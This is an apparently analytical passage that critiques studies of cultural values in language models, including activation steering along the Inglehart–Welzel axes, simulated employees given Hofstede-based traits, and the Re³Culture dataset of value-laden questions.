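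### Pushing one value and moving another

Dang and colleagues tested whether three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) keep different values separate. They used the secular and self-expression axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

To push a model towards one pole, they took the average difference between its activations for the two poles' options in 300 dilemmas, and added a multiple of it while the model answered 300 new ones. A push along one axis should ideally leave the other alone, so they calculated:

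Entanglement = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

The ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so Qwen moved about 0.8 units along the other axis for every unit it moved along the intended one. Adding a detailed country profile to the prompt reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but made little difference for the other two models. Dang and colleagues report that the coupling also appears when prompts alone shift the answers, so it is relevant to cultural cues.

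They suggest that the models mirror a real connection, because countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474. If both axes had the same spread, a country one unit higher on one would be about 0.47 higher on the other on average, so the models' coupling looks stronger than the human coupling. The ratio also ignores direction, so a random disturbance that moved a model along both axes would produce a positive ratio too.

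Some of the coupling between the axes may arise because their topics are related. One axis includes attitudes to homosexuality and the other includes attitudes to abortion, so steering along the first should sometimes move the second. Steering also affected more than values. Under one combination of steering and profile, Gemma's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 60.8 to 53.0 percent.

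The same problem probably affects Hofstede's dimensions, though the numbers don't apply to them. Across countries in Hofstede's data, power distance and individualism correlate at about −0.7, more strongly than the two map axes do. Suppose the description of the strict office raises deferential choices by 12 points and lowers individualist choices by 9. The description includes nothing about family or personal goals, so the second shift would have to come from what the model associates with hierarchy. A study that measured only power distance would miss that shift and make the cue's effect look more specific than it was.

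To build each country profile, the researchers took the answer closest to the country's average for each survey question and gave the whole set to one imaginary person, such as "Minh" from Vietnam. There may be no one in Vietnam who holds that combination of views. Some of the answers also look wrong. The imaginary Mexican is "not at all happy" and the Dane "not very happy", although both countries usually score well in happiness surveys. The answer scale was probably reversed.

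### Surveys and dilemmas

If a survey and a set of dilemmas measure the same values, a model should score about the same on both. In Dang and colleagues' tests, all three models were more secular and more self-expressive on the dilemmas than when they answered the World Values Survey questions directly. Dang and Masud (2026) report in an earlier version of the work, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, that Qwen and Gemma's answers to direct questions were more extreme than any country's average.

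Dang and colleagues attribute the shift to the models' underlying preferences, but the dilemmas may favour the secular and self-expressive options. If the 65 Vietnamese people who answered both kinds of question also look more secular on the dilemmas, the shift comes from the dilemmas rather than the models' underlying preferences.

The evidence that the dilemmas measure what they should comes from the same respondents and is weaker than it first appears. Dang and colleagues count six of the ten topics as supported because at least one of two statistical tests was significant for each. On respect for authority, the topic closest to power distance, one test gives the correlation of 0.58, but in the other, direct answers don't significantly predict choices (p = 0.90).

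A possible explanation is that the correlation uses the number of choices that "aligned", which may mean that they matched the respondent's own direct answer. Suppose everyone picks the anti-authority option 80 percent of the time, whatever they believe. Respondents who said they want less respect for authority will then match their own answers 80 percent of the time, and those who said they want more will match theirs 20 percent of the time. This produces a strong correlation even though the survey answers and the choices are unrelated. It would also explain why trust, another of the six supported topics, has a correlation of −0.30.

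Karinshak et al. and Song et al. each compared questionnaires with free text, and their results were not encouraging either. Researchers should therefore report a model's power distance score with the format that produced it.

### Simulated employees with cultural traits

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, instead built the culture into simulated people. They created 300 imaginary employees, gave them personality traits and had language models play them through six working days. At the end of each day, the model rated the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and psychological safety, which is the confidence that one can speak up without being punished.

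In one test, the researchers recreated the employees for six countries, adjusting their traits based on Hofstede's work. The correlations between the four ratings hardly varied by country, differing from the overall pattern by 0.014 to 0.038 on average. Up to 75 percent of the differences between countries matched the direction reported in published research, and the effects of power distance on psychological safety and creativity matched it consistently.

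Most of the difference between countries could come from the setup. A formula turns each employee's traits into a normal level for each rating, and the prompt includes that level. If the adjustment for a high power distance country lowers the normal level of psychological safety from 3.0 to 2.8 on the four-point scale, a model that stays close to the number in its prompt will reproduce the difference even if it has learned nothing about hierarchy.

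The stable correlations are even less surprising, because correlations within a country don't change if everyone from that country gets the same adjustment. Similarly, measuring people in identical shoes doesn't change how height relates to weight.

The 75 percent is also the highest figure, not the average. Guessing would get half the directions right on average, and with eight comparisons it would get six or more right about 14 percent of the time.

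The test isn't completely circular, since a model can ignore the traits it is given. Gemma 3 27B barely distinguished the countries, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B distinguished them strongly. But these results show how closely a model follows the traits, not whether power distance means the same thing for a model as for people.

Relationships that the researchers had not built in were much weaker. A day's events moved that day's ratings in the expected direction about 73 percent of the time, but the correlations were around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in studies of people. A fairer test of culture would leave out the normal levels, describe an office where juniors never contradict the director, and see whether psychological safety falls. When Vaid and Whillans removed the levels in a test of daily events, the share of effects in the expected direction rose from 71 to 77 percent.

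### Which questions involve a value at all?

A dimension can only affect an answer if the question leaves more than one answer open. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* applies this condition to its dataset, Re³Culture, which covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. GPT-5.2 sorted candidate questions into four groups, and only the fourth went into the dataset. The examples here apply these categories to the employee who has found a mistake.

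| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Too little context | "Should I do it?" |
| Facts or rules settle the answer | "Which form do I use to report an accounting error?" |
| The decision is made and only the wording is open | "I'm going to tell my manager about the mistake. Can you help me write the email?" |
| Values settle the answer | "Should I point out the mistake at the meeting?" |

Further filters kept only questions that people might really ask and whose main answer could change if value priorities changed. Members of each community then chose questions they rated as important, culturally distinctive and realistic.

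These filters would improve tests of implicit cues. In the email example, a description of the strict office might make the wording more deferential, but it can't change the decision to speak up. A test full of such questions would make a model look insensitive to culture. But one of the filters kept questions only if models already gave substantively different answers for different cultures, so a test built from them would exaggerate how often culture matters.

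More than 700 people filled in the VSM13 and a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then ranked the values that mattered in particular situations. The researchers used the Schwartz profiles to predict which of two values a person would rank higher. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the error may come from the language model that translated people's own lists of values into Schwartz's ten, but the result is still poor given that the same person filled in the questionnaire and ranked the values.

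Priorities also depended on the topic. Conformity received more emphasis than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of the total emphasis), but less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). General values and particular choices can therefore disagree in people as well as in models. Values also vary within a culture for both. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups in the same culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures.

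People with different priorities can also give the same answer. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* describes two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared most about accuracy, while the one from China cared most about public safety and social order. Both would have received the same score on a forced-choice scenario.
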